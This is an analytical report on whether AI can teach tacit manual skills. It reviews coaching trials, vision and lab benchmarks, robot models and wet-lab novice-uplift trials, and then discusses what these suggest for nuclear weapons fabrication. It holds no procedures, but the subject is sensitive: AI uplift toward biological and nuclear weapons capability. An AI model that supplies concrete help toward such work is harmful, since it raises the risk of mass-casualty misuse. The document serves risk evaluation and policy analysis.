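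The result also has other possible explanations. Huang and colleagues don't report how long each group practised, and they found that students with ChatGPT were more motivated, so those students may have put in more work. The videos-only group had nobody to ask, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT was better than a classmate or a textbook. The trial also didn't require students to work on a real or plastic tooth. GPT-3.5 is very old by 2026 standards, and a current model would probably give better answers, but it would still have no information about what the student's hands had done.

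Che, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, pooled twelve trials from medical training. AI systems that analysed images or movements improved scores by 0.47 standard deviations compared with ordinary teaching, while language models had no statistically significant benefit. But the language-model trials mostly taught students to question patients and reason about their answers, so they provide very little evidence on whether language models can teach manual skills.

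A person teaching over a video call falls somewhere between a chatbot and a simulator. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* (2026) describes a study by Mayorga-Young and colleagues in which students watched 80 minutes of videos, stitched synthetic skin on camera and then received advice over Zoom from a trainee plastic surgeon. Their score for completing the steps rose from 4.27 to 4.80 on the second try. The study had no comparison group, so some or all of the improvement may have come from having a second try. AI models can increasingly process video too, so they could pick up some of what the surgeon saw, but video doesn't capture what the students felt with their hands.

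### What only repetition can do

The experiments show that spoken coaching helps, but only in limited ways. A coach who can't touch the work can put the steps in order, explain what a good result looks like and suggest an analogy. If someone or something reports what the learner did, the coach can also name the error and propose a correction. This should shorten the early period when beginners waste attempts because they have misunderstood the task. A conversational AI can do most of this coaching, at any hour and without getting impatient.

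The learner still has to make the movement many times. People learn from repetition how hard they are pressing and how the material responds. Eventually they stop needing to think about each step, which frees their attention for anything unusual. In the McGill trials, even the best-taught students averaged below zero on the realistic operation, which put them closer to novices than to surgeons on the program's scale.

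Manual skill differs from facts, which a model can help people learn and keep. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic. Those who could use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, when nobody could use it. The benefit faded for students who had let the AI write their essay. A trainee welder could hand over her practice only by having a machine do the welding, and then she wouldn't learn to weld.

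It is still unclear how many attempts a good coach saves a learner. A welder might need dozens fewer practice joints if a coach improves her method, but only three fewer if the coach just explains the job. To find out which is closer to the effect of AI, researchers would have to follow learners with and without it for months, until both groups could do the work to a professional standard.

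## Models that can see the work, and machines that do it

The AI tutors at McGill could correct a student's technique because a simulator measured every hand movement. An ordinary workbench has no simulator, but nearly everyone has a phone with a camera, and many models now accept pictures or live video. A camera might remove the main limit on spoken coaching, which is that the coach knows only what the learner thinks to report.

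A picture can reveal details a learner would leave out. A photograph of the laser builder's bench would have shown the long lead, and one from Glasgow would have shown steel wire instead of silk thread. Anyone who knew what a working set-up looked like could have noticed either difference, but no photograph would have shown that the Glasgow group's piece of sapphire was poor.

Those pieces of apparatus were stationary. To coach someone while they work with their hands, a system has to capture the work, recognise its current state, detect an error, choose a correction, and give it in time to help. A failure at any step usually spoils the later ones.

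### What the camera misses

Cameras miss things for ordinary reasons. The learner's hands block the part that matters, clear liquids hardly show up, and a beginner points the camera at whatever she thinks is important. A headset camera follows her head, which helps only if she is looking in the right place. Even a perfect picture leaves out much of what a skilled worker relies on.

| What the worker senses | Everyday example | What a camera shows |
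|---|---|---|
| Force | A mechanic feels a bolt become tight | The spanner stops moving |
| Touch | A potter feels the wall of a pot getting thin | The outside of the pot |
| Heat | A cook holds a hand over a pan | Nothing, until something smokes or changes colour |
| Sound | A carpenter hears a saw start to strain | The saw still cutting |

Sound is the easiest of these to add because phones have microphones, although voice software often filters out background noise to make speech clearer. Force, touch and heat need extra sensors. Someone also has to establish what a good reading looks like, usually by recording experts at work with the same sensors. McGill had neurosurgeons who were willing to be recorded. In a trade whose practitioners are few or secretive, a coach might have the sensors but no expert readings to compare a learner's with.

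### What models make of a picture

Models still misread some pictures that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some in text and some with images. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The paper also grouped similar questions in fours, and the same five models got all four right every time in an average of 85.8% of the groups. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

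These figures probably overstate how often a model misreads an ordinary photograph, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. But a coach has to be right repeatedly. If a model read each picture correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of reading thirty pictures without a mistake. The five best models found the right answer to every question at least once in four tries, but a learner who asked four times and got two different answers still wouldn't know which to believe.

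Some models have done far worse on puzzles that require looking around a picture several times, as anyone watching a person work has to do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 such puzzles, including counting separate regions and finding shapes that appear only once. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. That was in July, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, so nine is unlikely to be the best score now. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November collection of 2,876 questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

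Misreading an image can matter more than reasoning badly about it. The models in *StateSight* (2026) had to work out spatial arrangements from images, and their most common error was misperceiving the image. A coach that misreads the image can give advice that would be sensible in a different situation from the learner's.

Laboratory images are even harder. Tests of scientific image-reading often use figures from published papers, which scientists have picked because they are clear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which instead uses 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. DeepTech, a Chinese technology publication, reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that OpenAI took the tasks from real experiments with the help of Ligo, an enzyme-design company. The models had to read microscope images, culture plates and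 instrument readings, find errors, and judge whether the evidence supported a conclusion.

GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points when OpenAI let it reason at length, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A careful student would probably have avoided some of its mistakes. When it counted bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. In another task, it correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples. OpenAI warned that the higher score didn't mean the model could make reliable judgments in a laboratory.

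A gain of 23 points between two models is large, so errors like these may soon become much rarer. A model that reads two-thirds of the evidence correctly could already help a beginner who checks its answers, but she would find them hard to check because reading the plate is the skill she is trying to learn.

### From seeing a mistake to correcting it

To detect a mistake in a video, a model has to know both what the learner is doing and what she should be doing, since a cook who forgets the salt, for example, makes no wrong movement. Researchers have built collections of first-person video to test whether models can detect such mistakes. One of them, CaptainCook4D, was released in 2023 and has 384 recordings of people cooking, who sometimes followed the recipe and sometimes departed from it on purpose. The errors include missing steps, bad technique and wrong temperatures. Some of these are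 easy to see on video, but a wrong temperature may not be visible until the food burns.

HoloAssist, another collection from 2023, comes closer to coaching. One person wore a headset and did a job such as assembling furniture or setting up a printer, while an instructor watched through the headset's camera and gave spoken advice. The researchers recorded 350 such pairs and marked the mistakes and the instructors' interventions, so that others could test whether a model would detect the same mistakes and intervene at the same moments. The recordings also show that a human instructor can coach through a camera, at least in jobs where most of what matters is visible.

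False alarms are a serious problem here because most of what people do is right. Suppose a learner makes 200 movements and ten of them are mistakes. A model that catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of correct movements will give eight correct warnings and nineteen false ones. She would soon learn to ignore it. A higher threshold for warnings would mean fewer interruptions but more missed mistakes.

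In 2025 researchers at Stanford and Princeton described LabOS, which brought this kind of coaching into the laboratory. Smart glasses show an AI model what the scientist sees, so it can follow an experiment and offer guidance as the work proceeds. To measure how much the glasses help beginners, researchers would have to compare beginners who wear them with similar people who have a printed procedure and perhaps an ordinary chatbot.

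A coach that has spotted a problem must still know what to do about it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects, up to a point where the laboratory had made a decision, and asked them to choose the next step in 20 such cases. The researchers marked each answer against 20 to 22 points drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the points and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

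The laboratory's decision may not always have been the best one, so some of the agents' answers could have been better than their marks. The agents showed they had the relevant knowledge when someone gave them a one-sentence hint, which an expert could supply but a novice usually couldn't. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that models also often gave bad advice in a 2025 trial at real laboratory benches.

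A conversational AI's advice will often come too late to prevent a mistake such as a spill. GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes over each LabBench decision, and Opus 5.5 took nearly 35. They had a whole set of records to read, so a question about one photograph should take much less time. Even so, longer reasoning delays the answer, and some mistakes happen in a second. McGill's tutor could interrupt in time because it had only six sentences to choose from, whereas a conversational AI can say far more.

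For now, a model that can see is most useful between attempts, when the learner can photograph what she has made and ask what went wrong. The photograph gives the model better information than her description would, and she doesn't need an instant answer. It helps much less when the mistake was pressing too hard, because it shows the damage but not the pressure that caused it.

### Building the skill into equipment

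The other way around the problem is to build a machine that doesn't need the skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a standard machine. A new user needs training on that machine, but doesn't need to have worked with Kary Mullis, who invented the method.

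Particle accelerators are another example. Cyclotrons once needed a builder from Berkeley, but Dennis points out that a company can now buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated accelerator, and use it to make computer chips. He argues more generally that what counts as tacit knowledge changes over time because manufacturers keep building parts of it into hardware.

Black-boxing can therefore spread an ability much faster than apprenticeship. The manufacturer's engineers had to work out which conditions the technician's touch had been controlling and find another way to control them. Every customer then benefited, though nobody had put her touch into words and her successors never had to learn it.

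Manufacturers also had a reason to automate DNA copying, because many laboratories wanted to do it. Building a reliable machine costs a lot, but a company that sells thousands can spread the cost and learn from customers' complaints. Few companies would do the same for a job that only a handful of places in the world need done, as with some weapons work. Those places have to adapt general-purpose equipment or build their own, and both require skilled people.

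### Robots at the bench

A robot that could follow written instructions might change this, because one machine could then do many jobs that are too rare to justify special equipment. Engineers hope to build such robots with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Most have learned from recordings of household and tabletop tasks. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one for laboratories, where a robot has to handle pipettes, screw caps and transparent liquids.

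They started with a small model that could already interpret images and text. They taught it to predict robot movements written as a code, much as a language model predicts words, and then added a second component that produces smooth motion. Real laboratory recordings are scarce and expensive, so they generated many in a simulator with 10,000 virtual laboratories. The simulator divides a procedure into basic actions such as picking up, pouring and pressing a button. It tries the procedure on different simulated robots and keeps only the attempts that succeed.

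LabVLA had the highest average success rate of the models that Ren and colleagues compared, including under conditions that differed from its training. But the comparison took place in another simulated laboratory. The training simulator also simplifies liquid, showing it as a coloured shape inside a container and moving it to the second container once the pour has succeeded. A robot could learn from this where to hold a beaker and when to tilt it, but little about how liquid drips.

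Ren and colleagues have some grounds for thinking that simulation is good enough. They cite another model, trained almost entirely on simulated demonstrations, that matched a leading model in tests on real robots. They also acknowledge that the physical part of an experiment "still falls almost entirely to a human operator at the bench".

Laboratories that use fixed machines instead of versatile robots are much further along. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to DeepTech, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes in six rounds, and the best recipe cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes a similar arrangement. AI agents designed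 molecules, laboratory robots helped to test them, and the agents used the results to design the next ones. Neither project needed a person with exceptional manual skill for each experiment, although GPT-5 did need a laboratory that Ginkgo had already built and got working.

### Whether to trust the machine

People who think the bodily barrier is eroding can point out that PCR is no longer a craft, that software can now run thousands of experiments through machines, and that robots that follow written instructions are improving. Others argue that the need for skill has only moved, because someone still has to set up and maintain the equipment and notice when its results are wrong.

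The best recent evidence on that last job comes from *AI Scientists' Last Exam*, or AISLE, which an international group of laboratories published in November 2026. According to DeepTech's article, the group connected seven AI models to two real automated laboratories, where they ran 4,079 experiments. Much of the work was harmless colour matching. A model proposed a mixture, the equipment made and measured it, and the model used the result to choose the next one. It usually had twelve rounds to reach the target.

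The models did much worse with real equipment than in simulation. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on the simulated tasks and 16.46 on the physical ones. When the target needed eight ingredients, none of the 54 runs on real equipment met the strictest standard. Choosing a recipe is different from moving a robot's arm, but the gap between simulated and physical scores is a reason to be careful with LabVLA's simulated results too.

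In some runs the researchers secretly made the equipment dispense slightly wrong amounts. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Claude retried an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that something had changed, but it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed that its results disagreed, attributed this to noise, and never recovered. Gemini had been the best at finding recipes when the equipment worked properly, but it did not recover in any of its three affected runs.

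An experienced technician might have stopped and checked the dispenser. The models could only choose another recipe, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and recovering 12 times out of 20 with no warning is a respectable result. Still, equipment can go wrong without stopping. In another AISLE task, the share of resin-dispensing attempts that met the standard fell from 86.9% to 32.9% as the resin got thicker. A buyer who knew only that the machine could dispense liquids would have discovered this through failed attempts.

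The evidence favours the second view for new or unusual work and the first for standard jobs. Most PCR users don't have the technician's skill, and they manage without it. But the skill that replaces hers, setting up a machine and finding faults in it, is easier to pass on. It is largely relational tacit knowledge, and much of it is in manuals, service notes and the memories of the manufacturer's engineers. A conversational AI is better suited to teaching this than to teaching a steady hand. Black-boxing and coaching can therefore work together, with the model explaining how to use a machine that does what words can't teach.

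The buyer still depends on the manufacturer for spare parts, repairs and sometimes permission to buy the machine. She also has to know when to doubt its results. Laboratories that use PCR, for example, run samples with known results alongside the real ones, because the machine will finish its programme even if the reaction has failed.

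## What wet-lab trials of AI help show for nuclear fabrication

To find out whether a beginner with a chatbot can do a real job, researchers have to put beginners at a bench, give some of them AI, and check what they make, because written tests and simulators can't show this. The few who have done so worked in wet labs, where people handle biological or chemical materials by hand. Nobody seems to have published such a trial for any part of nuclear weapons work, so the biology trials are the closest evidence available.

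### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials. Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no hands-on laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

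The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. Nobody had a laboratory teacher. Staff told participants what each task should produce and gave them a list of the supplies in the building, including some they didn't need. Participants had to work out the rest, and could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

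The five tasks stood in for laboratory work on viruses. Three of them formed a core sequence of cell culture, assembly and production.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

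The internet group had one more success on the core sequence than the AI group. More of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, and they did so about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. The difference in cell culture success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among regular attenders, but that comparison is less reliable because having AI may have affected who kept coming.

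Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task with the internet, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

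AI seems to have helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them, all but the last step of the assembly task. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will lead at most steps. Still, the result fits the idea that a model is most useful while a learner is working out what to do.

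The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of them uploaded images. Neither heavy use nor uploading images predicted success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think the models were less helpful than they had first believed, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

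Cell culture was also easier than Hong and colleagues had expected. It depends on keeping things clean and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it in eight weeks without a mentor or a chatbot. People can evidently learn some physical skills and some trained judgment from videos and repeated attempts.

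### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

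The virologists were wrong mainly about novices, whom they expected AI to help by only about ten percentage points. People who have done a job for years may forget how much they had to learn, much as the laser builders' hosts didn't realise what their visitors were missing. But only 17 virologists took part, so their inaccurate forecasts may be partly due to chance.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to finish the core tasks if the trial were repeated with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts make sense if the participants failed mainly because they lacked practice, but they are probably too low if the participants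 failed because the models gave them bad advice, since that advice can improve much faster than people's manual skills.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see why people had failed. They looked closely at the assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right materials from a numbered set and decide how to join them before doing any practical work. Participants could make both choices at a computer, using information they had been given.

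In the original count, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, 56 of those requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. The success rate among people who had chosen correctly was therefore 21%. Four people had failed by choosing the wrong materials and 44 had apparently failed at the bench, so missing hand skill looked like a much larger problem than poor choice of materials.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones. The notebooks showed which materials they actually used in their last attempt.

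| Stage of the assembly task | People remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started in the AI group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 of the 60 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. On this count, 17 people failed with a workable plan, and 31 failed with a plan that could not have worked however skilled their hands were. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

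That is probably too optimistic, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Counting only the last attempt also inflates the 41% figure, because someone who used the right materials, spoiled them through clumsiness and then tried the wrong ones would count as having planned badly. And 17 of the 29 people with a good plan still failed, so the reanalysis doesn't show that practical skill is unimportant.

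Many participants failed at a problem whose answer could have been written down, so their failures may not reflect a lack of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave them incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had earlier found that people with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. A novice who gets a confident wrong answer may spend weeks practising a procedure that can't work, and may blame her own lack of skill.

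Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly worded questions much better, which matters because beginners ask many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. They are probably right, at least for a task in which so many people failed at the planning stage. A better model would make less difference to the 17 who already had a workable plan, unless it could also help them find what they were doing wrong.

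Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. He adds that the participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, in which case the trial would underestimate what a determined person could get from the same models.

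### Smaller trials and computer-only ones

Los Alamos has run a small trial of its own, though in biology. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no wet-lab experience each had two attempts at a common three-day procedure. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

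| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Made a product that a laboratory test confirmed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group was ahead each time, but by only one or two people. If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI group at least this far ahead on the first attempt about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what either group could have done without that help.

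The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. In an earlier version of the trial, volunteers used a model that could watch and talk to them, but they found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Using o1 seemed to solve this, although people complained that its long answers slowed the work down. A model can explain a procedure well and still give wrong instructions for the machine in front of the learner. A colleague in the same room supplies this kind of relational tacit knowledge without thinking.

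Novices gain much more from AI when they can do the whole task on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, whose novices did slightly better than expert virologists on a written test, covered eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to models raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The figure of 4.16, which people often quote as "four times more accurate", is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5.

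Models made no clear difference on one of the eight tasks, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given participants the most important research paper for that task. The task also had other problems, including a missing section in the instructions. But the result suggests that much of the models' value on the other tasks came from finding and explaining the right source, and that they add less when the learner already has a good one.

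Hands-on studies by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to show more benefit from AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that novices with a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no numbers for these studies and doesn't say how well people did without AI, so they can't be used to estimate uplift. The link between use and success may also arise because persistent people ask more questions, or because people who get further have more to ask about.

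AISI also found that by mid-2025 some models gave better advice than experts about typical beginners' problems shown in photographs. At about the same time, Active Site's participants were uploading photographs of their own work, with no measurable benefit. The two findings are compatible because AISI's questions came with a useful photograph, while the participants had to take their own.

### Whether inexperience is a barrier

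In October 2026 SecureBio published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues that argues against relying on tacit knowledge for protection. They argue that people use the term for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision, or weeks without it, while following a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. They estimate that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

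Jia and colleagues accept that the most advanced skills are an obstacle, but say that the simplest kinds of biological misuse don't require them. They argue that basic skills are easy to acquire because training material is widely available, competence takes only weeks, and many procedures can work despite mistakes. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even teenagers have learned laboratory work at home.

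No direct reply to the essay seems to have appeared, but Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI had already argued the opposite in *Tacit Knowledge: The Missing Factor in AI Bio Risk Assessments*. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an expert. Students may need more than fifty tries just to move liquid accurately from one container to another, and someone working alone might fail for weeks without finding out why. Her main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included doctors and microbiologists. It sprayed what it thought was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody.

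A reader with laboratory experience replied that Olvera was exaggerating. The reader wrote that most of the work needs only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry, and that the cult was unusually incompetent. One famous failure certainly can't show how often such groups would fail.

The Active Site trial partly supports each side. The high success rate at cell culture suggests that Jia and colleagues are right about basic skills. But so many participants failed the first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, that the organisers had to introduce an easier standard on the second day, and only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence. The number of biology graduates is also weak evidence, because nearly all of them had teachers.

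Jia and colleagues have the better argument about the term "tacit knowledge", since treating it as a single barrier obscures the difference between a skill that takes two weeks to learn and one that takes ten years. But their case for basic skills depends on facts about biology. Nuclear weapons work lacks much of the training material that biology has, and an error there can have far worse consequences.

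### From the wet lab to nuclear fabrication

Nuclear fabrication means making a weapon's parts from nuclear and other special materials. No public trial has tested whether AI helps anyone learn it, so the comparison below relies on known differences between fabrication and wet-lab work. Most of these differences suggest that a model would help less than it did in the wet lab, though some could increase or reduce its help.

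| | Active Site trial | Nuclear fabrication | Likely effect on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Papers, textbooks and many videos | Much on ordinary trades, little on weapons work | Lower for weapons work, perhaps higher for ordinary trades |
| Kits and suppliers | Standard supplies, already in the building | Few ready-made products for the unusual jobs | Lower |
| Cost and speed of a retry | Unlimited free attempts | Scarce, guarded and expensive material | Either way |
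| Danger of an error | Mostly lost time | Possible injury or death | Lower |
| Number of specialties | One person did every task | Many specialists | Either way |
| Dependence on a state's industry | Laboratory and materials provided | Large plants needed first | Lower |

Both Active Site groups valued video of people doing the job more than any other resource. Almost no such video exists for weapons work, and a model trained on public material can't make up for that. In trades with a large civilian literature, such as machining, a model could help by saving a learner a lot of searching. It would help less if the learner already had a good manual and someone to explain it, as most apprentices do.

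Black-boxing has made standard biology products easy to use without understanding how they work. This helped both groups in the trial, as well as the models, because so many people have written about using the same products. Some weapons work requires one-off equipment. If a model can make up a red button that doesn't exist on a common laboratory machine, its advice about one-off equipment deserves even less trust.

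Active Site's participants could fail, ask the model why, and start again with fresh supplies. In cell culture, much of the benefit was that they needed fewer attempts. In nuclear fabrication, each attempt may use up material that took a large plant months to produce, so good advice that saves one attempt would be far more valuable, and bad advice would also do more damage. In the assembly task, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with an unworkable plan. A programme with enough material for only a few attempts would have to check a model's suggestions much more carefully than they did.

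Both wet-lab trials used tasks in which a beginner's mistakes were unlikely to hurt anyone. People who work with plutonium or enriched uranium can inhale it, start a fire, or cause a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction that can give those nearby a fatal dose of radiation. A sensible employer would have an experienced supervisor train a novice in such work rather than leave her to learn it from a chatbot, and the model has less to add when a supervisor is there. The same is partly true of work with dangerous viruses, which the trials didn't test either.

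Small gains from AI could add up over a long series of jobs. Suppose a project has ten jobs, each as hard as cell culture was for the trial's novices, with one chance at each. Without AI, a project would succeed at all ten about 0.3% of the time (0.553^10). With AI it would succeed about 2.4% of the time, nine times as often but still rarely. In the trial, however, the AI group's lead in cell culture made no difference to how many people finished the core sequence, because most of them got stuck on a harder task. A real programme would also give each job to a different specialist and allow repeated attempts, so its chances would depend less on multiplying these odds and more on whether the specialists' work fitted together. A trial of people working alone can't show whether AI helps with that.

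**Dependence on a state's industry.** Active Site provided a working laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that a novice could set one up or obtain the materials. Those tasks are the largest part of making a nuclear weapon. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that governments can control nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, while biological threats start from things that are common in nature. Even if a model taught a lone novice perfectly, she would still have no fissile material.

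The trials provide the least evidence about states that already have their own plants. Such a state would be training engineers and technicians rather than undergraduates, and they would have colleagues to ask. They might gain more from a model than Active Site's novices did, because people with relevant training can spot bad answers and ask better questions, or they might gain less, because they already know much of what they could learn from it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists now use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. According to the METR post, trials with teams of experts are essential but likely to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit than students.

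## Supplying know-how or shortening trial and error

In the Active Site trial, people with AI got cells to grow about six days sooner on average than people without it. The models may have supplied a skill the learners would otherwise have had to develop, which would make the models a **source** of know-how. Or the learners may have developed the skill themselves, as many in the other group did, but with fewer wasted attempts, which would make the models an **accelerator** of trial and error. People who write about AI and tacit knowledge often treat these two claims as one.

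Most objections to AI as a teacher of tacit knowledge concern whether it can supply that knowledge itself. A model has never held a welding torch and can't give anyone a feel for it. But it might save a trainee a month of practising on joints she has prepared badly, and she would then get the feel sooner.

### How to tell a source from an accelerator

An AI can also improve someone's work by doing the difficult part itself, without teaching them anything. Researchers could distinguish these cases by counting attempts, looking at the errors that remain, and testing how the person performs without the AI.

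| What the AI did | Attempts before success | Errors that remain | Work without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied the skill | Very few | Few of any kind | As good as before |
| Shortened the learning | Fewer than usual | Mostly slips of hand and eye | About as good as before |
| Did part of the work | Few | Few, until the AI is wrong | Much worse |

Advice should get rid of some kinds of error sooner than others, so the kinds that remain are informative. A trainee baker may spoil a loaf because she misread the recipe, or because she can't yet tell by touch when the dough is ready. If an AI only gives her information, she should soon stop misreading recipes but go on misjudging dough. If her touch improved just as quickly, that would be evidence that the AI could supply the skill itself.

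Active Site's participants needed fewer attempts at cell culture with AI, which suggests that it sped up their work. But we can't tell from the number of attempts whether they could have continued without the models.

### Why delay matters

Dennis wrote his article on tacit knowledge for the CIA's journal, so he was interested in timing. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A state with enough money and time and a civil nuclear power programme will be hard to stop if it makes the bomb a priority. Without tacit knowledge, though, its programme will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. He values the delay because it gives other governments time to think and to try diplomatic and economic measures.

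He also argues that the Soviet and British teams largely reinvented the skills themselves instead of learning them from the Americans. If programmes usually gain their skills that way, a tool that speeds up reinvention could matter more than one that passes on what experts know. It could matter even if it taught nobody anything, for example by picking a better trial to run next.

Dennis, who had no access to classified material, offers this as a probable answer. The delays in most of his cases, including Livermore's, have other explanations. Still, his weaker claim is easier to defend than the claim that missing skill can stop a determined state, since several states have succeeded without an experienced teacher.

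### Cycles and waiting

A simple model shows what an accelerator can and can't save. Divide a project into k stages, each of which people repeat until they get it right. The total time is then:

T = N₁t₁ + N₂t₂ + … + Nₖtₖ

N is the number of attempts, or cycles, a stage needs, and t is the time each one takes. Advice mostly lowers N. It has much less effect on t, which depends on how long the work takes, when materials arrive and how soon anyone can see the result.

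Suppose a dairy is learning to make two cheeses. It would need eight attempts to get each one right, or four with good advice. It can judge the fresh cheese after a week, but has to age the hard cheese for 26 weeks first.

| Cheese | Time per cycle | Without advice | With advice | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, one attempt at a time | 1 week | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
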